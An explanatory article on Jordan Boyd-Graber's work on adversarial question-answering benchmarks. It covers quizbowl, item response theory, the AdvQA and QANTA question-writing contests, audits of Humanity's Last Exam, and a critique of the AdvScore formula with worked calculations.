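# Jordan Boyd-Graber on whether benchmarks are truly adversarial: AdvScore and question writing in the age of language models

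## Adversarial questions and how test theory measures difficulty

In question-answering research, an adversarial question is a well-posed question that skilled people tend to answer correctly and AI models tend to get wrong. Researchers gather such questions into benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with an answer key) to find out where models fall short of people. Jordan Boyd-Graber, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has organised contests for writing adversarial questions since 2018. With Yoo Yeon Sung, whose doctorate he supervised, and several colleagues, he later studied whether the questions in these benchmarks are easier for people than for models, and how long that stays true.

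A question that every model gets wrong may be hard for machines, or it may just be badly written. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions, had this problem. Its makers tested every question on leading models and removed any that a model answered correctly, according to the University of Sydney (2026). This filter keeps faulty questions as well as hard ones, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. In a later audit, *HLE-Verified* (2026), reviewers confirmed 668 items as correct and repaired 1,143 others. After the repairs, models scored on average 30 to 40 percentage points higher on the items whose wording or key had been wrong.

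Answers from skilled people, unlike answers from additional models, help sort hard questions from faulty ones. If skilled people mostly get a question right, it is probably sound. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) start from this observation in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* and point out that earlier measures, such as the share of attacks on a model that succeed, include no human check. They add that a question that was hard for a model in 2020 can be trivial five years later. One round of human answers cannot reveal that, so somebody has to repeat the measurement as models change.

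### Quizbowl and *Trick Me If You Can*

Boyd-Graber came to the subject through quizbowl, a team trivia game that he played at school, at Caltech and at Princeton. A moderator reads a paragraph-long question, and any player who knows the answer may interrupt. The clues go from obscure to familiar, so the player who knows the most can answer first. Players call this structure pyramidal. A question about *King Lear* might open with a minor character and end by asking for the Shakespeare play about an aging king.

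Since 2012 he has developed QANTA ("Question Answering is Not a Trivial Activity"), a system that plays quizbowl, and has tested it against strong human players. *Can AI and People Play Nice?*, a feature by Carroll (2026) for the university's magazine, describes how the results have changed. QANTA beat the *Jeopardy!* champion Ken Jennings in a 2015 demonstration match. In May 2019 four other *Jeopardy!* champions beat the computer 190–160, helped by questions that called for lateral thinking. In a recent study, the system answered about 70% of the questions correctly and the human players about 55%. Computers are also catching up on questions written to exploit their weaknesses.

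Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), with Boyd-Graber as senior author, published the first large collection of such questions in *Trick Me If You Can*. They built a writing interface for quizbowl enthusiasts. As a writer typed, the interface showed a model's five best guesses and highlighted the words that had most influenced them. The writer could then change those words to try to make the model answer wrongly, or at least later in the question. Writers who could not beat the model could still submit their questions.

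One example question has Johannes Brahms as its answer. The author's first draft mentioned Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who had shown Brahms the theme behind a set of variations, and the system answered correctly. Pohl's name appears in the Wikipedia article on Brahms. When the author replaced the name with Pohl's job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, the system changed its answer to Chopin. The clue's meaning had hardly changed, and a person who knew the story could still use it.

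In this way 115 authors wrote 1,213 questions, 807 of them against an information-retrieval system, which matches the words of a question to stored text, and 406 against a small neural network. To check that the questions were fair to people, Wallace and colleagues mixed sixty of them with sixty standard questions from a high school national championship and read them to experienced players. The players got 89.7% of the adversarial questions right and 84.2% of the standard ones, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.16). They also buzzed in earlier on the adversarial questions, by a margin that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0047). But the accuracy of a third system, which no author had targeted, fell from 54.1% on ordinary questions to 32.4% on those written against the retrieval system.

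The contrast was sharper in live matches. In 2017, a system from the company Studio Ousia beat a team of expert humans 475–200 on ordinary quizbowl questions. On questions from the new set, a comparable human team beat the same system 300–30.

These results are good evidence that the collection as a whole was adversarial when it appeared, but weaker evidence about any single question. The controlled comparison covered sixty of the 1,213 questions, and the researchers expected the rest to be similarly difficult because they had gone through the same submission process. The effect also depended on the target, because questions written against the retrieval system were hard for the neural networks too, but questions written against the neural network had little effect on the retrieval system. About a quarter of the questions in a hand-checked sample were difficult partly because they contained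 clues that the models had not seen in old questions or on Wikipedia. That difficulty presumably disappears once a model has trained on more text.

### Why good trivia makes good test questions

Quizbowl also supplied a standard for the questions. In *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019) argue that a benchmark with a leaderboard amounts to a trivia tournament, since in both someone writes questions, contestants answer them and the organisers declare a winner. The trivia community has spent decades learning how to do this fairly, and AI researchers had mostly ignored what it learned.

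Ambiguity is the clearest case. Natural Questions, a benchmark that Google researchers built from real search queries, includes a question asking what year the US hockey team won the Olympics. The accepted answers are 1960 and 1980, when the men's ice hockey team won, but the women's team won in 1998 and 2018, and field hockey is also an Olympic sport. A system earns the point by assuming that the question means men's ice hockey, which the question doesn't specify. Trivia writers anticipate this problem. For example, a quizbowl question about the television doctor Gregory House, who lives at number 221B, states at the start that the answer is not Sherlock Holmes.

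A question must also separate strong contestants from weak ones. A question that every system gets right, or every system gets wrong, has no effect on the ranking. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger call the useful questions in between "Goldilocks" questions. In their simulation, a test made up entirely of such questions needed 2,500 items to tell two systems apart with 95% confidence. When three quarters of the items were too easy, too hard or wrongly keyed, the test needed 15,000. Tournament editors therefore spend most of their effort on the questions likely to decide the result.

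Trivia competitions also have a procedure for disputes. When a *Jeopardy!* contestant answered "endoscope" to a clue about a fiber-optic surgical instrument, a panel of judges ruled that this more general term was also correct. Benchmarks usually compare a system's answer with one or a few stored strings and allow no appeal. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger examined 100 cases in which a leading system had outscored an earlier one on SQuAD, a popular reading-comprehension benchmark. About two thirds of the wins were spurious, mostly because the two answers were essentially the same.

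Boyd-Graber and Börschinger accept that real users ask vague questions and that a useful system has to cope with them. But they argue that coping with ambiguity means recognising it, and that an answer key with one arbitrary answer rewards guessing instead. They also concede that trivia writers do not know what ordinary users need or which questions challenge computers. They claim only that trivia writers know how to find out who is better at answering questions.

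The norms of trivia matter even more for adversarial questions, because a writer who gets credit for defeating a model has a reason to be obscure. In *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*, Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024) therefore require questions to follow these norms as well as stump a model. But editors must use their judgement to apply the norms, and this does not produce a number that can be compared across benchmarks or years.

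### Item response theory

Sung and her co-authors based their measure on methods from educational testing. They reject the simple definition of an adversarial question as one that a human can answer and a computer cannot, because humans and computers both vary in ability. Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical method that accounts for this variation by estimating people's skill and questions' difficulty together, using only a table of right and wrong answers.

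The version they use is the two-parameter model, so called because each question has two numbers attached to it. Every answerer, human or machine, has a skill β. Every question has a difficulty θ and a discriminability γ. The chance that the answerer gets the question right is

p = σ(γ(β − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It gives one half at zero and flattens out towards 0 and 1 on either side. So an answerer whose skill equals the question's difficulty has an even chance, and difficulty has a concrete meaning: it is the skill at which the odds are even. Discriminability sets how sharply the chance rises with skill around that point, where the slope of the curve is γ/4. (Many textbooks use θ for skill instead; the notation here follows Sung and her co-authors.)

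If a question has difficulty 0.5 and γ is 2, an answerer with skill 1.5 has a σ(2 × 1) = σ(2) chance of answering correctly, about 0.88. An answerer with skill 0 has a σ(2 × −0.5) = σ(−1) chance, about 0.27. If γ falls to 0.1 and nothing else changes, their chances become σ(0.1), about 0.52, and σ(−0.05), about 0.49.

| Answerer | Skill β | Chance if γ = 2 | Chance if γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
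| Weaker | 0 | 0.27 | 0.49 |

With the lower γ, the two have nearly the same chance of answering correctly. As γ approaches 0, γ(β − θ) approaches 0 for both of them, so each one's chance approaches σ(0), which is one half, regardless of skill.

A computer estimates β, θ and γ, which cannot be observed directly, by searching for the values that best explain the whole table of answers. Suppose eight people try two questions, and four of them get each one right. The four who do best on the rest of the test get the first question right, while two of the best and two of the worst get the second right. Both questions have a success rate (the share of answerers who get a question right) of 50%, but IRT gives the first a high γ and the second a γ near zero.

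Sung and colleagues make the same point in the AdvScore paper with three questions about Georgia:

- Ambiguous: "What is a capital of Georgia?" (Atlanta or Tbilisi)
- Hard but well formed: "Who founded Tbilisi?"
- Easy: "What U.S. state has Atlanta as its capital?"

The ambiguous question and the hard one might have much the same success rate, and on that measure they look equally difficult. But knowing more geography does not help anyone guess which Georgia the writer had in mind, so γ for the ambiguous question is close to 0 and everybody's predicted chance is close to one half. The hard question rewards knowledge. It has a high γ and a high θ, while the easy one has a high γ and a low θ. (The example needs a key that accepts only one of the two capitals. If both count, the question is merely easy.)

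The example is a somewhat favorable case for the method, because an ambiguous question behaves like a coin toss only if about half the answerers choose the reading in the key. Nearly everyone gets some bad questions wrong, and the opening illustration of the AdvScore paper includes an ambiguous question that no human or model answered correctly. A γ near 0 fits such a question poorly. To give someone of skill 0 a 10% chance of answering correctly with γ at 0.1, the difficulty would have to be about 22, on a scale where most values lie within a few units of zero. The model can fit the failures much more easily by treating the question as very hard, which is the confusion between bad and hard questions that IRT was supposed to remove.

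Another parameter can deal with this. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) uses a version of IRT that multiplies the logistic curve by a ceiling, the highest chance of success anyone can reach on the item. The paper gives ambiguity as one reason the ceiling might be low. With a ceiling of 0.1, even the most skilled answerer fails nine times in ten. Sung and colleagues mention a similar parameter, feasibility, but leave it to future work and use a separate penalty for disagreement among human experts.

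Lalor, Wu and Yu had already brought IRT to the evaluation of language software in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016), partly because it allows a direct comparison between programs and people. Its use has since spread. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) lists leaderboards based on IRT, subsets of about 100 questions that reproduce the ranking from a full benchmark, and a proposal, in line with the Goldilocks principle, to test AI agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of attempts pass. IRT can also show that a benchmark is close to saturation, the point at which models get nearly everything right. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared repository of evaluation results, compares fitted difficulties across several datasets. Its estimates suggest that GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, may soon go from hard to saturated,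 while a set of Wordle puzzles should last longer because it is harder and more varied.

Boyd-Graber's group applied the method to adversarial questions in two papers. A January 2024 preprint by Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber describes a 2023 competition in which people wrote questions to stump language models, often with the models' help. The AdvScore paper turns IRT estimates into a single score for how adversarial a benchmark is, and tracks that score for four datasets, including the *Trick Me If You Can* questions, as models improved from 2020 to 2024. NAACL 2025, a leading computational linguistics conference, named it an Outstanding Paper.

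## Writing questions against language models, and with their help

In dynamic adversarial question generation, people write questions while seeing a live model's answers, and revise them until the model fails. The writers for *Trick Me If You Can* worked this way against fairly small systems. By 2023 writers faced much stronger models. In their January 2024 preprint, Sung and colleagues argue that large language models both hinder and help these writers.

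Language models are harder to stump than earlier systems because they have broader knowledge. They are also more opaque, so a writer whose question fails to stump one may never find out why. But more people now want to test the limits of these models, and seeing a model's output while writing can show a writer what to change.

Writers can also ask ChatGPT to help draft their questions. Sung and colleagues assume that writers do this ("we know authors use it"), but they did not measure how many did or how it affected the questions. They suspected that such questions might score well as adversarial but still be vague or confusing.

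### The interface

A writer first picks a Wikipedia page, such as "Apple Inc.", and its title becomes the target answer. The interface updates its feedback as the writer types a question about the company.

Part of the feedback is evidence from two retrieval systems, which search Wikipedia for sentences related to the question. The simpler one, TF-IDF, matches words and gives more weight to rare ones. Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR) is a neural network that compares meanings, so it can find a relevant sentence that shares few words with the question. Another model ranks their results. If the target answer ranks first, the writer has failed to fool the machine and should rephrase the question to lead the search away from that answer. If the machine's answer is wrong, the interface labels it "Fooled This Machine".

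The writer also sees answers from two language models. DistilBERT, a small model, picks its answer out of retrieved text, while Google's T5 answers from what it learned in training. The interface finds the words that most influence the prediction by altering the question and checking how the answer changes, then highlights them. In the Apple example it highlights "company", the word whose replacement is most likely to change the answer.

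Sung and colleagues left ChatGPT out of the live help because it was too slow to respond as people typed. Writers learned from a leaderboard whether their questions had beaten ChatGPT only after they had finished. The live help came from weaker models, and DPR searched only the 1,000 most popular Wikipedia pages. Sung and colleagues explain in the AdvScore paper that DistilBERT and T5 counted as comparatively strong in spring 2023, when the writing took place.

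### The 2023 competition

Twelve teams of volunteers from the trivia community and colleges wrote 399 questions. After editing, 184 of them went into a contest between eight human teams and four machines: DPR, T5, DistilBERT and ChatGPT.

| | Every machine failed | At least one machine succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Every human team failed | 73 | 8 |
| At least one human team succeeded | 90 | 13 |

Each of the 90 questions in the largest group was answered correctly by at least one human team but by no machine. Sung and colleagues count these as adversarial, though one correct team out of eight is a low bar for questions that skilled people should tend to get right. No team or machine correctly answered another 73 questions, or 40%. Sung and colleagues point out that some of these may be sound questions that turned out harder than their writers intended. Others may be bad, and it is impossible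 to tell from the count alone which are which.

The machines' failures are also less impressive than they look, because writers had revised their questions against three of them, DPR, T5 and DistilBERT. ChatGPT was the only one not used for live feedback, and its reported accuracy is inconsistent. The text of the preprint gives 40%, but a table comparing it with DPR implies 34%. Neither fits the contest results. If no machine correctly answered 163 of the 184 questions, ChatGPT can have answered at most 21 correctly, or 11%. The higher figures could come from a different set of questions, such as all 399 before editing, but Sung and colleagues do not say so.

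In the same comparison, 65% of the questions were answered wrong by both DPR and ChatGPT. Sung and colleagues infer that questions written against retrieval systems also tend to work against ChatGPT. But DPR got 97% of the questions wrong, so it would have missed almost any question that ChatGPT missed. Showing that the writers' work against DPR also made the questions harder for ChatGPT would require ChatGPT's results on ordinary questions of similar difficulty, which the study doesn't include.

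Sung and colleagues also fitted an IRT model and sorted the questions by their estimated difficulty for people and for machines. They found that 39% were hard only for machines, 36% for both, 13% only for people and 11% for neither. The fit looks too weak to add much to the raw counts. The highest discriminability they list is 0.193, and they restrict skill and difficulty to the range from −1 to 1. Skill and difficulty can therefore differ by at most 2, which keeps the predicted chance of a right answer between about 40% and 60% (σ(±0.193 × 2)). Such a model cannot account for 73 questions that nobody answered. The appendix to the AdvScore paper shows a similar problem, since the model predicted only a 55% to 57% chance of success for the best human team on three questions that the team answered correctly.

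### Vague questions

While working with the writers, Sung and colleagues noticed that some questions were too vague for either people or computers to answer, a problem they believe language models encourage. One rejected question, which they considered too subjective, asked for a video game movie, starring Chris Pratt and Jack Black, about "one of the most popular and well-known icons in video games". This is a mild case, because the cast is enough to identify *The Super Mario Bros. Movie*. A question that depended on a 1987 song with a line rhyming with "ketchup" was worse, because many songs fit. Such questions tended to have high estimated difficulty and low discriminability.

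The study's vetting rules name four faults:

- **Lack of factuality.** One question placed the film *Tár* among the 2024 Best Picture nominees, before anyone could know what those would be.
- **Lack of specificity.** The color of a flamingo's feathers could be pink or white, depending on the bird's age.
- **Subjectivity.** "Most famous" can mean many things, so a question about Columbus's most famous ship has several defensible answers. A revised version asks instead which ship supplied the timber for La Navidad, a fort in northern Haiti.
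- **Several acceptable answers.** The last Russian tsar, for example, goes by several forms of his name.

People can still disagree about how these rules apply. One question asked for a substance that can cause burns as a gas, can cause vomiting and sweating in high doses, and is the main component of acid rain by weight. The answer is water. Annotators marked the question as unspecific because many substances fit the first clues, but only water fits the last one. Trivia players might well enjoy it. It ranked second in estimated difficulty, but that alone doesn't show whether it was vague or clever.

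Models probably do not cause this kind of vagueness. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that earlier datasets contain the same faults, and the question about the US hockey team in Natural Questions came from search users, not from people trying to beat a model. In a preliminary trial for the AdvScore paper, paid crowdworkers also wrote many ambiguous questions, such as "Who led the final siege of Constantinople?" The January 2024 study did find a difference between groups of writers. Editors judged 57% of the trivia experts' questions acceptable, against 38% of the college students'. Practice in writing for human players probably explains part of the gap, but the preprint does not give the number of questions from each group, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

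### From 399 questions to AdvQA

The questions from this competition became AdvQA, the dataset that Sung and colleagues later scored with AdvScore. An expert editor first revised and filtered the 399 submissions. Eight teams of three or four trivia experts then played against the models in eight tournaments, each of which started with 30 questions. Players could object to a question as they answered it, and the organisers dropped those that players or editors considered unnatural or ambiguous, which left 182.

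The tournaments produced 780 human answers, a little over four per remaining question. If these were the same matches as in the January 2024 study, "every human team failed" may often mean that four teams failed rather than eight.

The organisers gave $500, $250 and $100 to the writers with the best question sets, and also rewarded the most skilled players. The January 2024 preprint describes an earlier formula for scoring the writers, while the AdvScore paper describes prizes based on AdvScore. Both scores require human answers, so nobody could calculate them during the writing. The interface could show writers only whether they had beaten the machines, so editors and players had to check the quality of the questions afterwards.

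The two papers also differ on who wrote the questions. The January 2024 preprint describes twelve writing teams, including college students. The AdvScore paper attributes all 399 questions to five expert writers from the trivia community, which would mean that students did not write the questions with the 38% acceptance rate. Sung and colleagues do not explain the difference. It matters to anyone who wants to repeat the process, because recruiting five experts is quite different from recruiting a mixed group and discarding more than half of what it writes.

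### Did the models help or hinder?

The study cannot show how much the models helped or hindered the writers, because everyone used the same interface. Measuring the help would have required some writers to work without feedback from models, and measuring the hindrance would have required comparable groups to write against older and newer models. Sung and colleagues also do not report how many drafts failed for each one that succeeded, which would have been useful. If anything, the contest results suggest that writers had little trouble beating the machines, though they had practised on most of the ones they beat.

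Sung and colleagues tried to measure the value of the retrieved evidence, using ChatGPT in place of a human. For each question, they gave ChatGPT the evidence and asked whether it was enough to answer. The evidence earned no points if ChatGPT rated it unhelpful and answered wrongly, one if ChatGPT rated it helpful and answered correctly, and two if ChatGPT rated it helpful but answered wrongly. DPR's evidence averaged 0.32 points and TF-IDF's 0.22. Sung and colleagues conclude that DPR was 10% more helpful for writing questions that stump ChatGPT. But the difference is a tenth of a point on a scale from 0 to 2, and the scale also gives points for right answers. The test also didn't involve anyone writing a question.

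The retrieved evidence was more useful for explaining why some questions worked. For example, when asked which actor had defended his wife with a slap at an awards show, ChatGPT answered Brad Pitt. It changed its answer to Will Smith when the researchers supplied a passage about the 2022 Academy Awards. ChatGPT apparently failed because its training data was out of date, and a question that relies on this will probably stop working when a newer model is released.

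### QANTA in 2025 and 2026

Boyd-Graber's group still holds writing contests under the name QANTA. In QANTA's *2024 Competition*, the organisers offered $50 for any set of ten questions that scored better than their own staff's, and editors inspected every submission. The following year, they put people and AI systems on the same side in matches. According to Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces*, a human team worked out its own answer to a bonus question before asking its AI teammate for advice, and the researchers scored the two separately. The human answers can therefore still be used to measure difficulty. Some teams abandoned good ideas after hearing the AI's advice. On a question whose answer was Luxembourg City, players who had been discussing Luxembourg drifted towards the AI's suggestions of Bonn and Brussels.

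QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* lists question sets on music and on spatial reasoning among the most adversarial, along with one by Boyd-Graber that was not eligible for a prize. One question described rhythms and themes from several works by Clara Schumann. People tended to wait for more clues, while AI systems confidently guessed Liszt or Chopin. Another question combined text about René Magritte with references to objects in his paintings. People often reached the answer, an apple, about halfway through, while several AI systems answered "skull".

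QANTA chose these as striking examples and published no success rates for them. They were probably exceptions. Although experienced writers wrote the questions with live feedback, the AI systems were more accurate than the human players overall, according to Maryland Today.

For 2026 the organisers asked for questions that mix text with photographs, artworks, maps or diagrams, and paid $5 for each one they accepted. QANTA's rules required questions to be original and unpublished, and barred writers from communicating with the computer teams. None of the listed rules mentions using AI to draft a question, though ChatGPT had been out for more than three years. The organisers did encourage writers to submit through the interface, because it let them test their questions on computer systems as they revised.

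QANTA's *What's a Pyramidal Adversarial Question* warns writers about much the same faults as the 2023 vetting rules, including "most famous", false presuppositions and questions like "Where is X?", which could be answered with a city, a region or a country. For images, it recommends cropping or redrawing famous pictures, since models have probably seen the originals. It also tells writers to make sure that nobody can solve an image question from the text alone. This seems to conflict with the 2026 call, under which the text clues before an image should be solvable without it, so that a skilled player can buzz early.

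The 2026 prizes address the risk of rewarding obscurity more directly. QANTA's *Prizes and Awards* lists separate prizes for quality and for being adversarial, each with $50 for the best question and $100 for the best packet. A writer can therefore win money for a well-made question that a model answers easily.

### A larger benchmark with the same filter

Questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) had to stump language models, but no group of people then took the test. The project had nearly 1,000 contributors. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions stumped the models and went to expert reviewers, and 2,500 ended up in the benchmark. Roughly one attempt in five succeeded, but this is only a loose measure of how hard the models were to beat, because contributors could adjust a question and try again.

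The rewards were far larger than QANTA's. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted. Reviewers with graduate degrees graded the submissions against a rubric, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues report model scores from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, but no human scores.

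FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% (± 3.7 points) of the text-only ones. According to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company blamed the incentive under which contributors had worked. An update to the post says that Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the benchmark, then did its own check and arrived at 18%, or 25% on a health-focused subset when it counted disagreement among experts differently.

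*HLE-Verified*, the later audit of the whole benchmark, passed only about 27% of the items as released. The rest were not necessarily misleading, because reviewers could not settle 689 of them, and some of the repaired items had mistakes only in the written solution, which does not affect a model's score. When the answer was at fault, it was usually wrong rather than incomplete or ambiguous. The repairs raised models' scores on the whole benchmark by 7 to 10 percentage points. On items with a corrected question or answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. The method may account for part of that rise, because the reviewers used models' answers to help find and fix the faults.

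Wrong answers were thus the main problem for the contributors to Humanity's Last Exam, while the trivia writers' main problem was vague questions. QANTA's safeguard would be difficult to copy at this scale. A good trivia team can attempt almost any question in AdvQA. But one of the published samples from Humanity's Last Exam, about the tendons in a hummingbird's tail, needs a specialist, and a fair estimate of its difficulty would need several.

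## How AdvScore is calculated

AdvScore gives each question a score that is positive when skilled people are more likely than skilled models to answer correctly, and negative when the models are more likely to. A dataset's score is the average of its questions' scores. Sung and colleagues published the current formula in 2025, after trying two quite different versions in 2024. Sung's dissertation, *Creating and Evaluating Human-grounded AI Tools for Challenging and Trustworthy Text* (2025), uses the same formula and prints the values used to calculate several questions' scores, so readers can check the arithmetic.

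### From answers to a margin

Sung and colleagues first fit a single IRT model to all the answers in a dataset, from both people and language models. For AdvQA's 182 questions, they estimate 364 numbers (a difficulty θ and a discriminability γ for each question), plus a skill β for each person and each language model. They assume that skills and difficulties cluster around 0 with a variance of 1, and they require γ to be positive so that more skill never lowers the chance of a right answer.

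They then take the people whose skill is above the average for people, and call the mean of their skills β_H. The same step among the models gives β_M. These two values stand for a typical skilled person and a typical skilled model, and they are the same for every question in the dataset. The margin is the difference between their predicted chances of answering correctly:

μ = σ(γ(β_H − θ)) − σ(γ(β_M − θ))

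For a given γ, the margin is largest when the question's difficulty lies halfway between the two skills. When a question is far too hard or far too easy for both, the two chances are nearly equal and μ is close to 0.

### Disagreement and the bonus

An ambiguous question could have a large margin without being a fair test, so the formula includes a penalty for disagreement among experts. Experts are people whose skill is more than one standard deviation above the human average, or roughly the top sixth if skills follow a bell curve. The IRT model predicts each expert's chance of answering correctly, and δ is the average distance of those chances from their mean. δ cannot exceed 0.5 because the chances lie between 0 and 1.

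The bonus κ rewards questions that separate strong answerers from weak ones. It uses Fisher information, a statistical measure of how much an answer reveals about the answerer's skill. At skill β the information is γ²p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer. It is highest where β equals θ, because there the result is most uncertain. Sung takes the area under this curve across all possible skills and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

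κ = 1 − e^(−area)

The dissertation leaves the area as an integral, but it is simply γ. The slope of the IRT curve at any skill is γp(1 − p), so the information there is γ times the slope. Adding up the slope over all skills gives the total rise of the curve, which climbs from 0 to 1. The area is therefore γ × 1, and

κ = 1 − e^(−γ).

κ depends only on discriminability, γ, and not on difficulty. When γ is 0.1, 1, 2 and 4, κ is about 0.10, 0.63, 0.86 and 0.98, respectively.

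The three parts combine as follows:

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Sung multiplies by the bonus instead of adding it, so a question with a small margin cannot score highly just for its discriminability. The divisor lies between 1 and 1.5, and the bonus can at most double the score. The size of the score therefore depends mostly on the margin, which alone determines its sign. Discriminability affects the score in two ways, since a high γ raises κ and also tends to widen the margin of a question whose difficulty lies between the two skills.

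### A worked example

Suppose that the skilled people in a dataset have an average skill of 1 and the skilled models an average of 0. A question has γ = 2 and δ = 0.05. The table shows its score if the difficulty is 0.5, halfway between the two skills, and if it is 3, far above both. (In a real fit δ would change along with the difficulty, but this would hardly affect the result.)

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 3 |
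|---|---|---|
| Person's chance | σ(1) = 0.731 | σ(−4) = 0.018 |
| Model's chance | σ(−1) = 0.269 | σ(−6) = 0.002 |
| Margin μ | 0.462 | 0.016 |
| Bonus κ | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| AdvScore | 0.82 | 0.03 |

At difficulty 0.5 the score is 0.462 / 1.05 × 1.865, or 0.82. At difficulty 3 neither the person nor the model is likely to answer correctly, so the margin and the score are both close to 0. This is an advantage over a filter that keeps whatever models get wrong, because a question that nobody can answer scores close to 0, whether it is faulty or just extremely hard.

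The opening figure of the AdvScore paper, which Sung reprints, gives scores for two real questions. One asks which compass direction appears in no US state's name (east). It has μ = 0.142, κ = 0.760 and δ = 0.097, which should give a score of 0.228. The figure shows 0.250, the result without dividing by 1 + δ, so someone probably left out that penalty.

The other question is which country has the world's largest desalination plant. With μ = −0.192, κ = 0.98 and δ = 0.147, its printed score of −0.331 is correct. Sung presents the low score as confirmation that the question is ambiguous, but the score is negative only because the margin is negative. Without the ambiguity penalty, it would be even lower, at −0.380. Dividing a negative number by 1 + δ moves it closer to 0, so when models have the advantage, more disagreement among experts raises the score.

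### Individual questions and their success rates

Sung also compares AdvScore with plain success rates on nine questions. Four are from AdvQA and five are from Bamboogle, a set of short questions that require combining two facts. The table below lists the nine questions from highest to lowest δ.

| Question | Dataset | People right | Models right | δ | κ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
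| Death of the man who gave the Checkers speech | Bamboogle | 20% | 17% | 0.156 | 0.985 | −0.350 |
| Third letter of the military's internet domain | Bamboogle | 52% | 33% | 0.152 | 0.983 | −0.338 |
| Father of the father of psychoanalysis | Bamboogle | 53% | 50% | 0.149 | 0.982 | −0.354 |
| Founding of the university where plutonium was discovered | Bamboogle | 45% | 17% | 0.127 | 0.972 | −0.365 |
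| Father of the father of observational astronomy | Bamboogle | 32% | 17% | 0.121 | 0.964 | −0.340 |
| Color of the sky in a painting by Aivazovsky | AdvQA | 67% | 8% | 0.106 | 0.963 | 0.188 |
| Book sharing a title word with an Eminem song | AdvQA | 33% | 0% | 0.102 | 0.983 | 0.179 |
| Country that writes German without the letter ß | AdvQA | 33% | 0% | 0.051 | 0.626 | 0.081 |
| Islands named by a German admiral | AdvQA | 33% | 10% | 0.034 | 0.504 | 0.051 |

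The μ column in the original table holds the human success rate minus the model success rate, not the margin, so the table here omits it. For the painting, that difference is 0.583, which would give a score of 1.03 in the formula instead of the printed 0.188. Working backwards from the printed score gives a margin of about 0.11.

People did better than models on all nine questions, yet all five from Bamboogle have clearly negative scores. Sung concludes that success rates are not enough to identify an adversarial question, and attributes such scores to a low or negative margin or to high disagreement. But only a negative margin can make a score negative, because the disagreement term, 1 + δ, is always positive. For the plutonium question, the margin works out to about −0.21, meaning the IRT model gives a skilled language model a chance of answering correctly that is 21 percentage points higher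 than a skilled person's, although people were actually 28 points ahead.

### Why every question in a dataset has the same sign

Sung and colleagues do not discuss the reason for this. People and models share each question's θ and γ, and γ is always positive, so the predicted chance of a right answer rises with skill on every question. If β_H is higher than β_M, the skilled person has the better predicted chance on every question and every margin is positive, while a higher β_M makes every margin negative. A question's difficulty and discriminability affect the size of its margin but not its sign.

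The published scores mostly fit this pattern. According to Sung, every question in AdvQA has a positive score. The same would be true of any dataset on which the skilled people have a higher average skill than the models, even if it contained questions that every model could answer and no person could. A positive score on every question therefore doesn't by itself show that the questions were carefully written and edited.

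The plutonium question is the opposite case. Models had the higher representative skill on Bamboogle as a whole, so the IRT model had to predict that they would do better on this question too. A γ closer to 0 would have shrunk the predicted margin, but the models' poor results on the question had little influence on γ. The human answers largely determine it, because 165 crowdworkers answered the Bamboogle questions, against about ten models. The question's κ of 0.972 implies a γ of about 3.6, which is presumably this high because stronger crowdworkers tended to get the question right and weaker ones tended to get it wrong.

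Sung treats the conflict between the two measures as a weakness of success rates. Success rates include every answerer, while the margin compares only the skilled ones. If the few models that knew the founding date were also the strongest, the success rate for skilled models would be higher than 17%. That could narrow the 28-point gap but probably would not reverse it.

The more natural explanation is that this version of IRT cannot represent a question that is harder for one group than for another. Educational testers call this differential item functioning, and they look for it because a question that is harder for one group than for equally skilled people in another may be unfair. Adversarial question writers are trying to create this difference. AdvScore can show that skilled people do better than skilled models on a dataset overall, but it cannot identify the individual questions on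 which they do worse.

One published margin is inconsistent with the formula. A table in the AdvScore paper's appendix gives a margin of 0.02 for a question about Henry I from FM2, a set of true-or-false claims whose average margin is negative. The table lists the question's κ as 0.01, so γ is also about 0.01. With γ that low, a margin of 0.02 would require a skill gap of about 8, but most skills lie within 2 of zero. The appendix also gives different margins from the main text for examples from AdvQA and *Trick Me If You Can*, so its figures may have come from an earlier fit or formula.

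### What the disagreement penalty measures

The paper also does not discuss what happens to δ when γ is low. On a question like the ambiguous one about Georgia's capital, every expert has nearly the same predicted chance of answering correctly. With so little spread, δ is also close to 0, so the question gets almost no penalty for ambiguity, even though the penalty was meant for questions like it.

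Suppose three experts have skills of 1, 1.5 and 2, and a question has a difficulty of 1.5. If γ is 0.1, their predicted chances of answering correctly are 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, so δ is 0.008 and the question loses less than 1% of its score. If γ is 2, their chances are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, so δ is 0.15 and the question loses 13%. The question therefore loses more of its score when it better separates the experts by skill.

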